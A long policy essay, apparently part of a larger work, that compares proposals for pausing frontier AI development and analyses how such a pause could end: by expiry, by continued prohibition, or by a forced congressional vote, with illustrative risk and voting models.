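Several AI companies have said they would stop if a model reached a dangerous level of ability, usually called a capability threshold, before they had safeguards for it. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, collects these promises. In 2023 Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if their abilities outran its safeguards. In 2025 Meta said it would "stop development" and OpenAI said it would "halt further development" in similar circumstances.

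On paper, these company policies default to prohibition, because work stops until the safeguards are good enough. But the company runs the tests and decides whether the model has reached the threshold and when the safeguards suffice. It can also change its commitments. OpenAI's 2025 policy lets it adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy and dropped its promise to pause regardless of what its competitors did. No outsider could hold Amazon to its pause on selling facial recognition to police either, though Amazon did extend it.

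In their press release, Sanders and Casar accuse all three companies of having done nothing meaningful to back up their words. Anthropic has since delayed its next model. Amodei (2026) announced in November 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that the company had put off pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, "by at least six weeks, from November to January". Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it does what its developers intend) and the security of the files that contain the trained model. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision, and called six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

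Anthropic's delay looks like a smaller version of the pause proposed in the 2023 letter, with a minimum length, work to do in the meantime, and no outside body to check that the work is finished. It is about a quarter as long and binds only one company, but it is still the clearest case so far of a leading lab holding back training for safety reasons. Anthropic will decide in January whether it has met its own standard, as the disadvantages of further delay grow every week.

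### Asking for the ability to pause

Much of the industry's support in 2026 has been for the ability to pause rather than for a pause itself. In June Anthropic argued that the world would benefit from being able "to slow or temporarily pause" work on frontier models, Quartz (2026) reported. Its conditions were that the leading labs all take part and can credibly show that they have slowed, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. In the same article, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa doubted that Anthropic sincerely wanted to slow down. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the American government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for slowing automated AI research. Neither text called for a pause to begin, so neither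 needed terms for ending one.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that on 12 September the four largest labs endorsed a slower pace of development. Altman added that pacing does not mean stopping. Amodei had set out a range of possible international agreements, from a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses to a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself, with a full pause as the hardest to reach. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) also reports an objection from Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere. He complained that a handful of powerful labs in one country would agree on the limits among themselves. Those labs would presumably also agree on when to relax them, and companies still trying to catch up would have no say.

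Amodei's most specific proposal for a law would require companies to pause for 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop the next one, alongside mandatory risk assessments and independent audits. The government might also gain the power to block training or a release, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), which summarises an Axios report. David Sacks, a White House adviser, called the plan regulatory capture, meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain.

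The 60 to 90 days appear to work as a waiting period that ends in permission by default. If the auditors were late or the government did nothing, the company could use the model to develop its successor once the period ended. The burden of acting in time would fall on officials, as it fell on opponents of driverless trucks in Kentucky, but officials would have at most three months, while the Kentuckians had two years.

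### The proposals compared

The table gives the position in early December 2026. It separates the two parts of the superintelligence bill because different bodies could lift them.

| Proposal | Default | Study clause | Who can lift it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 open letter | Permission, after at least six months | Labs and experts to write safety protocols; no report | Each lab | No major lab paused |
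| 2025 statement on superintelligence | Prohibition | None | Nobody named | No government has adopted it |
| Draft treaties of 2023 and 2025 | Prohibition while the treaty is in force | Drafters of the 2025 text want its thresholds studied further | Member governments | Drafts only |
| Data-centre moratorium bill | Prohibition | Quarterly reports by the energy secretary, not tied to the end | Congress and the president, by a law that says so | In committee; dies in January 2027 |
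| Superintelligence bill, pause on advanced AI | Prohibition | Expert board to advise; no date announced | A new Department of AI, by issuing rules | Unveiled in September 2026; dies in January 2027 |
| Superintelligence bill, permanent ban | Prohibition | Same board | Congress and the president | Same bill |
| Amodei's 60- to 90-day pause | Apparently permission | Risk assessment and independent audit | Nobody; the government could block the next step | Proposal |
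| Company capability thresholds | Prohibition, by company policy | The company's own tests | The company | Companies can rewrite them, and Anthropic has |
| Anthropic's training delay | Permission, after at least six weeks | None; internal work on security and alignment | Anthropic | In force until January 2027 at the earliest |

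## Designing the end of an AI pause

Most proposals for an AI pause would keep the ban in place until somebody lifts it, but few drafters explain why they prefer this to an end date. Researchers were already arguing about the choice in 2023. That March, Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote in *Time* that a moratorium on large training runs had to be "indefinite and worldwide". In September, the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued in an online debate that an indefinite pause would be much worse than a brief one. He thought campaigners who called for a pause without specifying its length made an indefinite one more likely.

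### The case for an end date

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes how a brief moratorium could become a "de facto permaban". He compares it to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. When the date for restarting arrives, the people in charge decide to wait a little longer, and they do the same at the next date. This need not be irrational, because if officials are usually healthy and middle-aged, they can wait decades for the benefits of advanced AI, and so can their successors. Bostrom expects competition to prevent this in most cases, but not where one dominant country or an international body has broad discretion. The UN biodiversity convention's moratorium on "terminator" seeds has lasted more than 25 years on similar terms.

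Bostrom thinks a long wait is harmful because people would go on dying of illnesses that superintelligence might cure. In his models, a long wait is best only if the initial danger is very high and safety research moves at a moderate speed, fast enough to make waiting worthwhile but too slow to finish soon. Otherwise he favours a pause of months or a few years when the system is nearly ready. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström read Bostrom's paper as mostly an argument for rushing and called that position abhorrent.

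In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic, calls it a glaring moral omission that Bostrom counts only people alive now. Carlsmith makes a similar calculation. About 0.75% of people die each year, and he puts the yearly chance of an existential catastrophe from other causes at about 0.1%. Even if safe superintelligence removed both risks, another year's delay would be worth it if it cut the danger from AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage points. He expects that to be easy for the first few years and much harder over decades, so he distrusts very high bars for lifting a pause, such as formal proof of safety. The 2025 statement's "broad scientific consensus" is another very high bar.

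The earlier cases give little support to the idea that an end date also speeds up the study. Colorado's task force had an end date and reported late with no findings. A date does make legislators return to the subject, as the Swiss parliament has done five times. Since 2021, the Bundestag, whose fracking ban has no end date, has ignored its own legal duty to review the ban.

The better argument for a fixed end is that it makes a pause easier to agree on. Maryland's Senate and Kentucky's legislature both passed restrictions that lapsed into permission, and governments may likewise be more willing to sign treaties that expire. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) surveys treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate and the ozone layer. None sets criteria for ending the treaty once it has achieved its purpose, but several have fixed terms or let members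 leave. The 1991 American–Soviet arms reduction treaty, for example, had a 15-year term with optional five-year extensions.

Finke recommends a five-year limit on the computing power used to train AI. During that time, the agreement's members would create an organisation to propose conditions for relaxing the limit. If they could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. Finke warns that with a fixed end date, companies that expect the limit to lapse will spend the pause preparing for a burst of development, and everyone who wants to influence the renewal will know when to try.

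### The case for continued prohibition

Yudkowsky wanted an indefinite ban because he expected the first serious mistake with superintelligence to kill everyone. Officials can revoke a drilling permit and a school can switch off its cameras, but nobody has a proven way to recall a gene drive, so it is a closer comparison to superintelligence. If a pause guards against harm that nobody can undo, restarting too early is a much worse error than restarting too late.

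No one can promise that safety research will finish by a set date. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) describes a scenario in which the most advanced model would pose about 57 times the monthly risk a regulator allows. At Gan's central guess for how productive safety research is, a lab would need at least 17 months to reduce the risk to the allowed level, even if it used all its computing power for safety research. If the research were half as productive, it would take about 34 months. A legislature choosing a two-year end date could not know which figure was closer, because nobody has measured safety research in these terms.

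The same ignorance is a problem for a ban that ends on a condition, since officials cannot certify a level of danger that nobody can measure. Some supporters of a pause accept this. The AI Futures Project, which writes detailed scenarios about AI, has published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a plan in which the United States and China pause in 2035 and restart in 2040. According to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, the pause could continue indefinitely if the safety problems remained unsolved.

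A lapse could also let companies use stored-up computing power all at once. A pause on training does not by itself stop them buying chips. If their computing power doubled every six months, as in Gan's scenario, they would have 16 times as much after two years. The AI Futures Project compares this unused computing power to dry tinder. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, cited the "overhang" in the 2023 debate as an argument against pausing at all.

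How much it matters if AI development speeds up after a failed deal depends partly on how dangerous one thinks AI is without a pause. The research group Forethought points out in *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* that someone who expects near-certain extinction loses little from the speed-up. Someone who puts the risk at 10%, and expects a shortage of chips to keep progress gradual, has much more to lose.

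In Gan's scenario, however, a one-year pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe by nearly 5 percentage points even if nobody learns anything during it. The lab restarts with more computing power, so it spends fewer months with each dangerous model before reaching the last one. This result assumes that doubling the speed of development does not make each step riskier. That is doubtful because testers would have half as long to find problems, and Gan accepts that faster catch-up could add risk if the assumption fails.

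An overhang builds up during a pause whether the default is permission or continued prohibition. But a lapse on a known date is the worst way to release it, because every company can stockpile chips for that date. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) includes the option of also pausing the production of new AI chips, which would limit the overhang but prevent ordinary users from getting more chips.

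### How AI differs from the earlier cases

Gas companies in Maryland and Waymo in Washington had nothing to sell there until officials let them in, whereas the leading AI companies already have products on the market. A pause on training would let them keep selling their current models, and a researcher interviewed in a summary by Reed thinks society could spend years learning to use those better. Companies still trying to catch up would lose more. The leaders might come to like a long pause, though their investors are betting on growth. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), roughly 40% of the stock market is tied to AI.

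The small number of leading AI firms should also change who pays for evidence. In the earlier example, a firm would pay for a study alone if no more than five shared the market. Under a prohibition default, a leading AI company would therefore have good reason to fund safety studies, which Maryland's gas companies did not do. The harder problem is whether to trust the results, because the companies hold the models, test records and training details, and a regulator would struggle to distinguish safety research from research that makes models more capable.

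If an AI pause lapses into permission by default, the companies it restricts have a reason to hand over evidence slowly. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviews a framework with this flaw, although that framework regulates releases and does not pause training. It requires the government's AI testing centre to evaluate a model before release, but lets the developer release the model anyway if the centre misses its deadline. If the centre were too understaffed to meet its deadlines, developers could release models without a completed evaluation.

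AI also changes faster than officials usually work. Dario Amodei makes this point in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, noting that four years ago AI could hardly program and that it now produces most of the leading AI companies' code. Washington's consultants did most of their research on driverless cars in 2024 and published it in 2026. A similar delay could make the main findings of an AI study obsolete.

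Rivals abroad limit how long any country can pause alone. *How to pace the US frontier* (AI Futures Project, 2026) estimates that America leads China by four to eight months. China would need longer, about a year, to catch up if American companies stopped, because much of its progress comes from learning from American models and methods. A two-year American pause would therefore outlast the lead unless China paused too.

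Even a joint pause could become harder to sustain over time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that both stop training while their computing power keeps growing. The country that is behind needs 12 months to reach the leader if it starts cheating at the outset, but only 5.7 if it waits until month 24, so the leader has less time to notice and respond. Deterring cheating therefore takes more monitoring as the pause goes on, and at about month 19 the monitoring costs more than the countries gain from cooperating. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend the agreement to almost 32 months, while doubling it would make the agreement unworkable from the start. Gan chose these figures for illustration, but they suggest a late report could do more damage to an AI pause than to any of the earlier moratoria.

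### Who may lift the ban

England let a single minister decide, and its fracking policy changed twice in five weeks, so companies could not rely on it. Germany left the decision to parliament, which has not made it. An AI pause needs a procedure between these two, and it should not leave the decision to the companies. OpenAI itself argues in *A blueprint for a federal framework* that no single lab should decide the pace of AI. Anthropic has accepted that a credible pause must specify what lifts it and who decides, but a commentary from the National University of Singapore complains that the company answered neither question.

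Carlsmith suggests a regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft without building them. Companies would send it evidence that their next stage of development was safe, and the regulator would approve or refuse that stage. He would apply the standards again at each stage because he thinks it is misleading to imagine one pause that solves the problem for good.

Such a regulator doesn't exist yet. *The scramble* (2026), a forum post on how a president might respond to an AI emergency, predicts that there would be no multiyear process to build an expert agency first. A pause law should therefore create the agency on the day it takes effect and set a deadline for the agency to publish the conditions for restarting. Finke's five-year agreement has a similar sequence. Without that deadline, the agency could prolong the ban by writing its rules slowly.

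Requiring the agency's approval as well as a new law would give one more body a veto. If the House, the Senate, the president and the agency each had an independent 60% chance of agreeing, the chance of lifting the ban would fall from 22% to 13%. A better division would let the agency approve small, reversible steps on its own and leave the full restart to Congress.

An international regulator would be harder to build. Its inspectors would need to see companies' most valuable secrets, and Carlsmith expects each country to assume that the inspectors would pass those secrets to its rivals. Members would also need to be able to withdraw if a country outside the agreement began to catch up. Finke suggests four months' notice, because the fastest construction of a very large AI data centre so far took about four months.

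Whoever decides also needs a test that a company can pass or fail, unlike England's "compelling new evidence" standard. Finke sketches one in which testers get a fixed time to make a powerful model produce harmful output. In one trial of this kind, testers spent 3,000 hours and none succeeded in all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded in all ten within five days. A law could name the type of test and let the agency keep making it harder.

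### Funding and permitted research

Colorado's facial recognition task force had almost no budget, and California's truck bill would have required a report only if legislators funded it. Congress could instead appropriate the whole cost of the AI study in the act that creates the pause and let the agency spend it over several years. A later Congress that disliked the findings would then have to pass a law to take the money back.

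The study would need access to companies' systems and records as well as money. The AI Futures Project wants outside auditors to have the same access to company systems as employees. The law could also let a company restart only after it handed over the records the agency asked for, so a company that delayed would prolong its own pause. Colorado let some schools keep their cameras without requiring them to record searches and errors, and so missed a similar chance to gather information. A pause could let companies keep selling existing models on condition that they report failures, including any they find in their own tests.

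Research has to continue during the ban, or nobody will learn enough to end it. Switzerland allowed field trials of GM wheat and got results. Germany allowed four fracking test wells but let state governments refuse them, and none were drilled. An AI pause should therefore not let anyone who is content with the ban veto the research.

Safety research can also make models more capable. To address this, the AI Futures Project would set aside a share of each company's computing power for safety research and require the company to publish nearly all the code and results. A company that used this share to improve its models would be devoting its own computing power to advances that its competitors could copy. The group would start the share at about 5% and raise it to about 25% once auditors were confident that the rule worked. But the publication requirement would discourage companies from running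 experiments on their most secret systems, which most need study.

Safety research could also help an international pause last longer. In Gan's model of two countries, verified safety research by both sides extends the agreement from about month 19 to month 25, because each side then has more to gain from cooperating and less from cheating.

Permitted research cannot answer every question. The researcher in Reed's summary notes that experiments on today's models can only approach superintelligence from below, and Bostrom expects safety work to be most productive once the dangerous system exists. New York's schools face the same problem with facial recognition. This is a reason to use the study to assess whether companies can safely take the next step, rather than whether superintelligence is safe.

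### Keeping the report current

During a training pause, methods for building new models would keep improving even though the most advanced models stayed the same. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, after two years a company could match a banned model with an eighth of the computing power. A limit on computing power set at the start would no longer cover that model, and a report written in the first year would understate how easily a small or secret project could catch up. In comments on a California report, the Institute for Law & AI says that updating is perhaps the most important element of an AI policy.

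The law could require a short update every three months on computing power, methods and incidents, with a final report based on the latest update. It could also let the agency lower the limit on computing power between reports. To prevent a hostile agency from lowering the limit until nothing was legal, the law could tie each change to measured progress in methods.

### A forced vote and a penalty for lateness

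A report does not guarantee a decision, as the case of Germany's fracking commission shows. A pause law could require both chambers of Congress to vote within 60 days of receiving the report. Congress already uses a similar procedure for some trade agreements, voting on them within a fixed period and without amendments. Either chamber could later change its rules, but it would have to do so openly.

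How votes are counted also matters. In California, senators who did not vote in effect helped to end the ban on facial recognition with police cameras. An AI pause law could count only votes cast, so that members could not decide the outcome by staying away.

If only the report can trigger the vote, a late report delays it. The law should set a final date for the vote whether or not the report has arrived. If the final report is late, the latest quarterly update could automatically take its place. Congress took the same approach for its 1990 food-labelling rules. Replacing the report would penalise the agency, which would lose the chance to explain or qualify its conclusions. The law could also transfer the unfinished work and its remaining funding to a second team.

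A late report should not change the legal status of training. Companies would gain by withholding evidence if lateness ended the ban, while extending the ban would reward opponents for finding reasons for more study. The hammer provisions in hazardous waste law worked partly because the companies they would have hurt could press EPA to finish, but EPA's hurry also produced rules that a court sent back. Quarterly updates would reduce the risk of a rush by spreading the work over the whole pause.

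A report delivered on time can still be wrong. *What Plan A Cannot Verify* (2026), a forum critique of the AI Futures Project's plan, imagines disasters in which monitoring works but regulators defer to companies or approve plans whose risks they underestimate. Publishing dissenting opinions with the report would give legislators some protection against these failures.

### Restarting in stages

New York's education commissioner lifted part of the ban on biometric technology in schools but kept facial recognition prohibited. California's regulators allowed robotaxis in stages. A staged restart matters more for AI because it can gradually phase in the computing power that accumulated during the pause.

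In Gan's scenario, a lab normally spends half its computing power on making models more capable. After a one-year pause, it could restart at its old pace with an eighth of its computing power, and after two years, by the same formula, with one thirty-second. In the two-year case, a regulator could cap that share at about 3% when training resumed and raise the cap as each new model passed its tests. If methods had also improved during the pause, the cap would have to be lower still.

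Lifting a pause in stages weakens the argument that a pause must either last forever or end in a rush, but it works only if someone can check how companies use their chips. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* describes a restart that relies on openness, with companies publishing their algorithms and giving others access to their models. The leading country would have to give up much of its technical advantage, which its government may not accept.

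### A two-year pause under three end clauses

Suppose Congress bans training above a set amount of computing power for two years and China adopts a matching ban. A new agency must report by month 18 on whether training can safely resume. Congress could choose any of these end clauses:

- Permission: the ban ends at month 24 unless Congress extends it.
- Prohibition: the ban continues until Congress passes a law to lift it.
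- Prohibition with a forced vote: the ban continues, but both chambers must vote on lifting it by month 20, even if the final report is late. A yes vote takes effect at month 24.

The table gives the chance that training is legal at month 24, using the same invented odds as earlier. The House, the Senate and the president each have an 80% chance of wanting training to resume after a favourable report, and a 60% chance after an inconclusive report or none. Suppose also that congressional leaders hold a vote only half the time if the law does not force one. Under the plain prohibition, suppose they wait for the report if it is late.

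| End clause | Favourable report at month 18 | Inconclusive report at month 18 | Report delayed to month 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | Over 99% | 97% | 97% |
| Prohibition | 26% | 11% | 0% |
| Prohibition with a forced vote | 51% | 22% | 22% |

After a favourable report, the permission clause lets training resume, as the report supports, but Congress has not enacted the agency's recommended safeguards. Companies could restart at full speed with two years of extra chips. Under the plain prohibition, training stays illegal about three times in four, even though the agency thinks it can safely resume. Companies would try again to lift the ban, with about a 59% chance of at least one success in three independent attempts. The forced vote doubles the chance of lifting the ban on the first attempt, and the bill that lifts it can include the safeguards.

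An inconclusive report makes almost no difference under the permission clause, so companies that hold the evidence would have little reason to help the agency reach a clearer answer. Under the plain prohibition, an agency that feared blame could write a vague report and let the ban continue. A forced vote would make members take a public position. If they voted to continue the ban, the law could require a second report within six months on the questions the agency left open, followed by another vote.

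If the report is late, the permission clause ends the ban six months before the agency has finished, and companies may have trained new models by the time it does. Under the plain prohibition, training stays banned without anyone having to act. But the agreement with China may collapse before the report arrives. Under Gan's equations, extended to month 30, a country that began cheating then would need only about four and a half months to catch up. If the agreement did collapse, Congress would be under pressure to lift the ban whatever the agency had found.

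The forced vote at month 20 carries a 22% risk that Congress lifts the ban before it has the final report. Congress could remove that risk by forbidding a restart without the report, but the agency could then keep the ban going by never finishing the report.

The permission clause would be riskiest if the report found serious danger. Even if the House, the Senate and the president each had an 80% chance of wanting to keep the ban, an extension would pass only about a quarter of the time, because leaders might never hold the vote. Training would be legal the other 74% of the time.

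These figures depend heavily on how often leaders avoid a vote. If they always held one, the forced vote would make no difference when the report was on time. The table also assumes, as before, that the three bodies decide independently. Under these assumptions, the study matters most with a forced vote, where a favourable report raises the chance of a restart by about 30 percentage points compared with an inconclusive one. The difference is 15 points under the plain prohibition and 3 under permission.

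The choice of default then depends on which mistake is worse. Suppose an inconclusive report leaves a 10% chance that restarting would cause a disaster. Continuing the ban is better if the disaster would be more than nine times as bad as the harm from waiting. A disaster involving a toy or a school camera may not be that bad. Continuing the ban would almost certainly be better for a system that might kill everyone, even on Bostrom's view that waiting would lead to many deaths, provided that the extra time reduces the danger. If safety research had stopped making progress, waiting longer would only postpone the same risk, and the case for the ban would depend on whether people were willing to give up the technology altogether.
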